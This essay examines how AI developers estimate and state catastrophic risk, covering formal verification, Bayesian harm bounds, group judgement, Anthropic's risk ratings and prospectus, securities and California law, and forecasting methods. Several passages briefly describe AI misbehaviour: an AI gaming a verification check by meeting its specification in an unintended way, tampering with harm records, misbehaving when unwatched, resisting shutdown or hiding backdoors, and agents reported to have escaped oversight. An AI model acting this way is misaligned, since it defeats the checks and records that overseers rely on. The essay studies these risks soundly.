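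Even in mathematics, people have to check exactly what a proof shows. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI had published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. That proof, from September, assumes a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026) describes a proof released in November by Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that assumes no such force. A headline such as "fluids can blow up" fits both results, but the formal statements show whether an outside force is assumed.

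No comparable statement exists for "this AI model causes no catastrophe". RobotCorp would have to define harm and decide which harms count as caused by the agent, for instance when a customer misuses code the agent wrote. It would then need equations for how the agent's output affects factories and people. If AI can write proofs of almost any length, the shortage of proofs matters less, and more of the remaining doubt is about whether the specification and the model of the world are right.

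If proofs become easy to produce, specification gaps may also become more dangerous. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that made random changes to IronFleet's code until it found one that removed the protection against repeated requests and still passed verification. This took an average of 18 attempts for one of the three functions they tried, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third. An AI system that writes both a program and its proof can search far more effectively. If it is rewarded for passing the check, it may find a program that meets the specification in a way nobody wanted.

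### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending formal verification to AI systems and their effects on the world. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder where Dalrymple worked, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach.

They think testing cannot give enough assurance for powerful AI. They note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT's model for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but now that engineers understand structures better, fewer than 0.4% collapse per decade.

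Their proposal has three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing power. So a guaranteed safe system may still have a stated probability of causing harm.

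Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5. At level 1, developers use a simulator they trained but can't inspect. At level 3, human experts have checked the whole model, and at level 4 it follows from the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. RobotCorp's force limit is a specification of this kind because it concerns only the number that the program passes on. Proving that nobody gets hurt would require a model of motors, bodies and the people who walk past.

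Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from 0 to 7. The force limit would be at level 3, which covers limited properties that people can write down by hand. At level 7, the specification would include everything people might want in every situation. Engineers already write specifications for collision avoidance and medical devices, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to specify a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

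Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should also cover all potential future effects that matter for the specification, which is a very demanding condition. Nuclear risk assessment has the same completeness problem, but the need to melt the fuel physically limits the accidents it has to consider, and AI has no similar limit.

### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues answer this objection in three ways. Their first answer is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a developer has proved that the system is safe according to the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The developer should then believe that the system will be safe with probability at least

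(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is an honest way to turn a proof into a belief, but it requires a value for ε. To meet RobotCorp's target, ε has to be below 1 in 10 million per task, the same rate the company would have had to establish by testing the agent directly. If its only evidence for the world model is the model's past correct predictions, it needs as many of them in a row as it would have needed harmless tasks. The proof saves work only if the company has some better reason to trust the model, such as well-tested physics. RobotCorp may have such a reason to trust what the model predicts about motors, but it has none for what the model predicts about the people who use its robots.

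Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. If so, such models must be possible. But a system with a harmful plan has to predict only whether that plan will work, while a verifier has to consider every way an action could do harm. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't check. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest specifying a set of things people might do and requiring the AI system's actions to be safe for each of them. This is safer than guessing one behaviour, but a larger set leaves the system fewer permitted actions.

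Their last answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, because a reviewer can then check whether it includes, for example, the configuration of a test environment. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration connected Claude to the internet, and a proof about the test software alone would not have ruled that out. But explicit assumptions can still be false, as seL4's assumption about timing shows.

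### A limit on harm from many theories

A developer who doesn't know which world model is right could use many at once. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out what such a set of models can guarantee. They assume that the models all fit the evidence so far and that one of them is correct. A developer who always acts on the highest probability of harm that any of the models gives then can't underestimate the true probability.

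Some theories fit the evidence much worse than others, so the method gives each theory a prior weight and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It then goes through the theories from the most to the least plausible. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the more plausible ones. Let P* be the prior weight of the true theory. If α is less than δ × P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every point in time,

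true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept.

Unlucky data can lower the true theory's weight, but the chance that the weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never falls that far, it always stays above α. Because all the weights add up to 1, a weight above α is enough for the method to keep the true theory, so the highest figure among the theories kept is at least as high as the true theory's.

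Suppose RobotCorp wants a 95% guarantee, so δ is 0.05, and the true theory may have started with a weight as low as 1 in 1,000. Then α has to be below 1 in 20,000. After some testing, the company has three theories about what happens if the agent gets access to a new factory.

| Theory of the agent | Weight after testing | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| It works as it did in the tests | 98% | 1 in a million |
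| It is less careful on unfamiliar machines | 1.9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| It misbehaves when nobody checks its work | 0.1% | 1 in 10 |

The method keeps all three, so its upper limit on the risk is 1 in 10. The average weighted by plausibility is about 1 in 10,000. If these weights are RobotCorp's degrees of belief, that average is its own estimate of the risk, and the guaranteed limit is about 1,000 times higher. A company could therefore truthfully publish "at most 1 in 10" without revealing what it believes.

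Bengio and colleagues tried the method in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 turns. A reward above a certain size makes the game explode. With a small α, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions, the agent often died, and the estimate was usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 50%. With intermediate values, the method did about as well as using the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems.

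In the game, the agent started with 1,024 equally likely descriptions of the rewards, one of which was always correct. This satisfies the theorem's most important assumption, that the true theory is in the set with a weight above zero. Nobody can ensure this for an AI model at work in the world. If the true theory is missing, then P* is zero, no α is small enough, and the guarantee no longer holds. Data may still favour the closest theory available, but that theory can predict everyday behaviour very well and be badly wrong about a rare disaster. Bengio and colleagues hope that later work with partial theories could avoid the need for a theory that describes everything correctly.

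The method also has to learn what harm is from records. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit any data equally well. If an AI system tampers with the records, the theory about records starts to fit better, and it does not count the tampering as harm. Before any tampering, the method will probably keep both theories if α is small enough, so a safeguard could block the first attempt if the true theory counts tampering as harm. Records can also fail without tampering, as they did while Anthropic's biology filters were off for contractors.

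Even with the right theories, developers would have to approximate the calculation with a neural network, because the exact version takes too much computing. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the AI system proposing the actions has not learned to exploit errors in that network. They proved the theorem for exact probabilities, so developers would still have to judge how far to trust the approximation.

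## Whose belief does a company's safety case state?

After the tests and proofs, people in the company still have to judge the remaining risk, and they may disagree. The company nevertheless publishes one rating, and how it gets from their opinions to that rating can matter as much as the opinions themselves.

Suppose RobotCorp asks three reviewers whether its agent is safe to release. They agree that it is safe if two premises are both true, and unsafe otherwise. The first is that the tests would have exposed any dangerous tendency, and the second is that the checks would catch dangerous code once the agent is in use.

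| | Are the tests good enough? | Are the checks good enough? | Is the agent safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this a discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), they proved that no procedure, majority voting included, always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements if it lets members hold any consistent set of views, counts all members equally and applies the same rule to every statement.

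RobotCorp can avoid the theorem's result by treating premises and conclusions differently. If the reviewers vote only on the premises and the company draws the conclusion itself, it will conclude that the agent is safe. If they vote only on the conclusion, it will conclude that the agent is not safe, but will have no agreed reason why. Engineers write and review safety cases premise by premise, so the first method is the natural one for them. With that method, RobotCorp would publish a conclusion that two of its three reviewers reject, even though nobody has lied.

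People can also agree on a conclusion but disagree about the reasons for it. Both teams that reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report endorsed its risk assessment but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues did not accept all of these doubts, and decided to publish rather than wait for consensus. The published argument therefore only partly records why people at Anthropic accepted the assessment.

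In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group can have its own beliefs, even ones that most of its members don't share, if it keeps its judgements consistent and acts on them. RobotCorp could believe that its agent is safe even though two of the three reviewers don't, but it would have to plan and buy insurance on that basis. If the executives instead decide whether to release the agent using their own private estimates, the safety case may not state anyone's belief.

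### Averaging two assessors

Probabilities have a similar problem. Say that a safety case needs two premises, which both assessors consider independent. One assessor gives each premise a probability of 0.9, and so gives the conclusion 0.81. The other gives each premise 0.1, and the conclusion 0.01. The company can average first and then multiply,

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

or multiply first and then average,

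(0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41.

The results differ because the assessors disagree in the same direction about both premises. Learning that the first premise is true would be a reason to trust the optimist, who also expects the second to be true. Someone who thinks the two assessors are equally likely to be right would then raise the probability of the second premise from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5, or 0.82. Averaging each premise separately ignores this connection. If one assessor had instead given 0.9 and 0.1, and the other 0.1 and 0.9, the first method would still yield 0.25, but the second would yield only 0.09.

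The geometric mean of the odds is a common alternative to the ordinary average. It gives 25% again when applied to the premises, and 17% when applied directly to the two conclusions. The company could therefore report 17%, 25% or 41% from the same opinions, while one of its assessors believes 81% and the other 1%.

When risks are small, averaging people's probabilities before multiplying them can make a system look safer. Harm at RobotCorp requires the agent to write dangerous code and the checks to miss it. If one engineer puts each probability at 1 in 100 and another puts each at 1 in 10, averaging first gives a risk of about 1 in 330, while multiplying each engineer's probabilities first gives about 1 in 200. A company that has a different team estimate each part can't multiply first, because nobody has estimated the whole risk.

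### Low risk now, high risk later

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly agreed. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger had also co-written the internal review of the pilot report, which endorsed a rating of "very low".

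These statements look contradictory only if they concern the same event.

| Source | What the statement covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | expected catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "low" |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | above 10% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, September 2025 | the future of AI goes "really, really badly" | 25% |
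| Anthropic's prospectus, autumn 2026 | advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | none given |

Hubinger's statement covers every developer's AI, including systems nobody has built yet. According to Gaydio, Hubinger wrote in the same post that "the risk from present models is low" and that his worry was superintelligence, which he expected to come from AI building smarter versions of itself.

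Someone can consistently believe that current models pose a low risk and that AI poses a high risk over the next decade. Suppose AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone this year, and the chance doubles every year. Over ten years the total is about 10%, and about half of it falls in the last year. A developer could then correctly rate the risk from its current models "low" for several years in a row.

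The two beliefs are still connected. Anthropic's ratings cover present actions that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding backdoors for future models to use. Anyone who accepts both figures must therefore think today's models are unlikely to be doing this. But the misalignment rating leaves out the later danger a release could add by making rivals hurry, so an executive could honestly sign a "low" rating for every model and still think the race as a whole has a 25% chance of ending in disaster.

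Amodei's figure is much less precise than Hubinger's. *Amodei on AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that he was answering a question about his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, and described the outcome in his own words without giving a date. He also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The two probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre outcome, so either "badly" covers a wide range of outcomes or the figures are only rough. Two years earlier, Fortune (2023) had quoted him as putting the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". A reader can't tell whether he had become more worried or was describing a different event.

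Other people use "doom" just as loosely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The newsletter Interconnects gives Hubinger credit for at least writing "kill all humans". Its author thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but expects AI to cause harm. People who disagree with Hubinger's 10% may therefore share many of his other worries.

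Neither man's figure is the company's. Hubinger introduced his with "I personally think", although he also wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. That is one person's impression, but it is evidence against the idea that calm executives are overruling anxious researchers. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson's official reply to Coxon, which said AI would bring "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". That statement is consistent with a risk estimate of either 1% or 25%.

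### Pressures on the published figure

Competition pushes developers to rate the risk from their own models lower. A higher rating can mean more expensive safeguards or a later release, and customers may prefer a rival that reported a lower risk only because it checked less carefully. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing frontier development.

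Warnings about AI in general harm a developer less, and some people think they benefit it. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would suit the dominant companies. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people thought it was either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The marketing theory doesn't fit Coxon well, because he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested, so he would gain nothing from a higher valuation. He also claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press, in which case the figures they give publicly would be too low.

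Shareholders who lose money can sue over a danger that the company left out of its prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors, but they have little to gain from suing over one it included. Lawyers therefore add warnings freely, but a probability would give a plaintiff something to dispute. Anthropic devoted about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of its draft prospectus to risk factors, compared with about 38 of 277 at SpaceX, which also develops AI. Anthropic warned that models could resist shutdown, and that their possible awareness of evaluations "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the version it filed in October, it also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From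 Runaway AI* (2026).

Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, called the warning extraordinary. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the public version, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, plays the danger down "quite a lot" and tries to sound like a normal company. Both reactions make sense, because the filing describes an alarming possibility without indicating how likely Anthropic thinks it is. The warnings are also addressed to investors who might lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else.

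Despite the warnings, investors put more than $81 billion into Anthropic on November 19, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). That price is weak evidence of what the investors believe about extinction, because if everybody dies, money in the bank is worth no more than Anthropic's shares.

Fear of liability can lead a developer to disclose more about risk or less. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT. A developer that fears such a suit has a reason to disclose more. But in November, four advocacy groups quoted Amodei's 25% estimate to a California court as evidence that Anthropic and its rivals know how dangerous their work is. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups write that the companies assign high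 odds to "their creations" causing devastation, although Amodei had been asked about AI in general. A company lawyer who reads this will probably advise executives to stop giving numbers.

The groups also quote an amendment to Anthropic's filing, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The betting test of belief fails in practice as well as in theory for disasters of that size, because nobody sells the policy whose price would show what the developer believes.

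There is less evidence about staff morale. A high published figure would make employees ask why they are still building the system, and would probably make hiring harder. If the figure were well below what employees privately believe, the most worried could leave and speak out, as Coxon did. Using a word such as "low" instead of a number avoids some of this conflict.

### Opinions under securities law

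American law deals with stated beliefs most directly when a company sells shares. *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015, concerned a supplier of medicines to nursing homes. Omnicare had written in its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought shares sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which doesn't require investors to prove that a company meant to deceive them.

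The court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a speaker who says "we believe" does assert that they hold the belief. If RobotCorp wrote "we believe the risk is low" and its executives thought otherwise, the statement would be false. An opinion can also contain a factual claim. "We believe the risk is low because a second engineer reviews all the code" is false if no second engineer does, even if the company sincerely believes the risk is low.

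A sincere opinion can still mislead through what it omits. Investors who read that a company believes its conduct is legal will normally assume that it asked a lawyer. The court said that the company could mislead them by leaving out that it hadn't, or that its lawyers had advised the opposite. By the same reasoning, investors would expect a developer that states a belief about risk to have tested its models and listened to its own safety staff.

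The company doesn't have to report every doubt, however. In the court's example, one junior lawyer questions a practice that six senior colleagues have approved. The company may leave out that doubt, even if the junior lawyer later proves right. A developer whose senior safety researchers rejected its rating would have a much weaker excuse for leaving out their objections. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had disagreed about the August rating, which makes it harder to claim that the report hid the dispute.

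The court did not have to settle whose belief counts, because the pension funds did not claim that anyone at Omnicare had disbelieved the statement. Lower courts have disagreed about this in fraud cases, where investors must prove intent. In 2004 the federal appeals court in New Orleans considered the state of mind of the officials who had made or approved a statement, and refused to combine what different employees knew. Four years later the appeals court in Chicago said that investors can sometimes prove a company's intent without naming a person. Its example was a carmaker that announces a million sales when it has made none, so somebody senior must have known the announcement was false. An estimate of catastrophic risk is unlike that example, because colleagues with the same information can honestly differ by a factor of 100.

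Section 11 covers registration statements, not risk reports. But securities fraud law covers other public statements that investors rely on, and several appeals courts have applied *Omnicare*'s reasoning to fraud claims too. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, that law may cover its risk reports.

### California's ban on false statements

A California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), applies directly to risk reports. It came into force in January 2026 and, as enacted, forbids developers of the largest models to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how they manage that risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.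 The model must do so in one of several listed ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25% are mostly outside the rule because they concern AI in general.

The rule exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone is not enough. Anthropic's staff presumably believed the company's February 2026 rating of "very low" for help with biological weapons, which would satisfy the good-faith condition. If a court found the rating materially false or misleading, it would then have to decide whether it was reasonable for Anthropic not to have noticed, for about nine months, that the filters were off for contractors.

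The ban on misleading statements could also affect how a developer presents a model-conditional probability. Suppose RobotCorp publishes 1 in 10,000 as "the risk" while its own analyst advises it to plan for 6 in 10,000. The published figure may follow correctly from the model, but readers would take it for the company's whole view. Stating the model's assumptions alongside the figure would be a good defence. Publishing the word "low" instead would be even easier to defend, because the state would struggle to show that such a vague word was false. The law therefore gives developers a reason not to publish the figures that would reveal most about their beliefs.

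The penalties are small for the largest companies. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but for weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. This allegation concerns what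 OpenAI did, so the company's logs and staff testimony can help settle it. It would be much harder to prove that OpenAI had published a probability it did not believe.

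## Can beliefs about rare catastrophes be elicited and checked?

A court can compare a company's promises with its logs, but the logs don't show how likely its staff think a catastrophe is. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the newspaper columnist Harford (2026) attacks such estimates and suggests that people "just make up a number". Forecasting researchers try to prevent that by rewarding people for honest answers and comparing the answers with what happens. This works well for everyday events but much less well for very rare events.

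### Scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. The most common is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a RobotCorp engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the company's checks will miss at least one piece of planted code next month. If the engineer reports 30%, the expected score is

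0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

Reporting a reassuring 10% gives 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25, and reporting an alarming 50% also gives 0.25. In general, someone who believes p and reports q expects a score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q equals p. A scoring rule is proper if honesty is the best policy in this sense. Some natural-looking rules are not. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring, the engineer would expect 0.3 + 0.4q and would do best to report zero.

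The penalty for dishonesty almost disappears when probabilities are tiny. The table compares two claims about a disaster under two proper rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened.

| Stated probability | Brier, no disaster | Brier, disaster | Logarithmic, no disaster | Logarithmic, disaster |
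|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000000001 | 0.99998 | 0.00001 | 11.5 |

Until a disaster happens, the two claims get almost the same score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. After a disaster, the logarithmic rule separates them, but the Brier rule barely does because both claims get close to the worst possible score.

If RobotCorp docked the engineer's pay by $10,000 per penalty point, reporting 1 in 100,000 instead of a true belief of 1 in 1,000 would reduce the engineer's expected pay by about one cent under the Brier score and $36 under the logarithmic score. Almost any commercial reason to report the lower figure would outweigh that loss.

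Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction occurred. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q can be graded only if extinction doesn't occur, so the expected Brier score is (1 − p)q². The Brier score normally rewards honest reports, but here the forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting zero, whatever the value of p.

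*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Organisers randomly assign accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams can get their scores within days, even for a question about 2100. If the teams can't collude and everyone expects the others to think carefully, the best strategy should be to work out the most reasonable answer and report it.

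But reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict other people's opinions. If every forecaster makes the same mistake, they score well by repeating it, and someone with a better but unpopular view scores higher by hiding it. Karger and colleagues want to trust such scores only where they also help predict real outcomes, which is hardest to establish for existential risks.

Readers can also mistake a prediction about opinions for the probability of an event. Members of one panel of AI experts predicted what share of the panel would later say that a "rapid" scenario had most closely matched AI progress by 2030, and their average answer was 23%. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, objected that the report had presented this figure as the scenario's probability, and the organisers corrected the wording.

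### Weighting experts by their record

The nuclear study NUREG-1150 gave all its experts equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method at Delft University of Technology that instead weights experts by how well they answer questions in their field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn.

For each question, an expert states a low value, a middle value and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time and above the high value 5% of the time. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose the truth falls outside an expert's range on five questions out of ten, when it should do so on about one. Counting only those misses, the probability is about 1 in 600, so this expert would get almost no weight. A second score rewards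 narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

Colson and Cooke (2017) tested Cooke's method on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. It did better than equal weighting in 32 of them when judged on the same questions used to set the weights. Because that is a lenient test, they also set the weights with 80% of the questions and judged the result on the rest. Cooke's method still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. On the held-back questions, its answers were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but about twice as informative.

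This is a good record for quantities that experts can estimate from experience. The main objection is that skill on such questions may not carry over to unprecedented events. RobotCorp could ask its staff how many planted faults the checks caught last year, and the people who know the test data would do well, but they might have no special insight into whether the agent would behave differently in a new factory. Ten or 20 questions also can't show whether an expert's claims of 1 in 100,000 are accurate, because they barely test even claims of 1 in 20.

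A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity provides some direct evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran it with 169 participants, some of them experts in the relevant fields and others superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. Accuracy on these had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks, so weighting participants by accuracy would have barely changed the average estimate of those risks. The more accurate forecasters may still be better judges of extinction risk.

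Forecasters in the tournament also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all the settled questions. Forecasters with a good overall record can therefore still be poor judges of AI, which is the subject that matters for an AI safety case.

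### How people read "unlikely"

Most developers publish their beliefs about risk in words, which a scoring rule can't grade until somebody turns them into numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the report, meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

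The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tried to prevent this with a published scale. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from one of the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. About a quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Many answers fell outside the scale's ranges even when the volunteers had it available.

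Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers consistently took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the range next to the word, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought their answers closer to the scale and made people in different countries agree more. Harris and Corner (2011) found that people assigned higher probabilities to the same word when the outcome was more severe.

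A reader of an AI risk report may therefore take a "very low" risk of catastrophe to be much higher than the developer meant. A published scale would help, but the climate panel's scale is too coarse to copy. Its lowest grade, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 get the same label.

### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, builds numerical models of how AI could do harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start by choosing representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. They estimate how often such attacks begin, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. Historical data provide the baseline without AI. Experts then estimate how much an AI model with a given benchmark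 score would change each value. A computer runs the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' probability distributions, producing a range for the expected damage per year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 50%, the success rate to 3% and the damage per success by 20%. No factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage more than triples, to about $65 million a year.

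Errors multiply in the same way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts that SaferAI researchers helped to organise. It points out that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. If each of the four values in the example could easily be wrong by a factor of two, independent errors would typically put the result out by a factor of about four, but if all four errors went the same way, it would be out by a factor of 16.

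Jackson and colleagues also warn that many of these models may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. A lower bound can help a developer compare safeguards, but it is a poor basis for assuring anyone that a system is safe. A modeller who knows that the estimate leaves out most scenarios presumably believes the real risk is higher.

No one can yet compare the risk models' main predictions with events. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that these models describe haven't happened, and the models exist to help prevent them. The workshop's participants suggested two partial checks. Modellers can vary an input to see whether the answer depends on it, which shows where the model is fragile but not whether it is right. They can also compare one step of the model with an experiment, such as a trial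 of how much an AI system helps novice hackers. The experiment is better evidence because it could prove one of the model's numbers wrong.

SaferAI has also tried using language models in place of human experts, as in the Delphi experiment on AI safety cases. Participants in the workshop were interested because few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk, but some worried about the lack of evidence that the method works. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, since the estimates come from the kind of system whose danger is in question.

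### Panels of experts and panels of models

The Forecasting Research Institute asks people directly about catastrophe. Its panel began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the people alive.

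In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models answer similar questions. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) explains that the institute picks the four models that score highest on an index of general capability, with at most one from each model family, and publishes the median of their answers. Each model searches the web for itself and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources, according to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The process runs every week.

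The table also includes the superforecasters' answers from the 2022 tournament, as *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports them.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | – | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
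| AIRO's four models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

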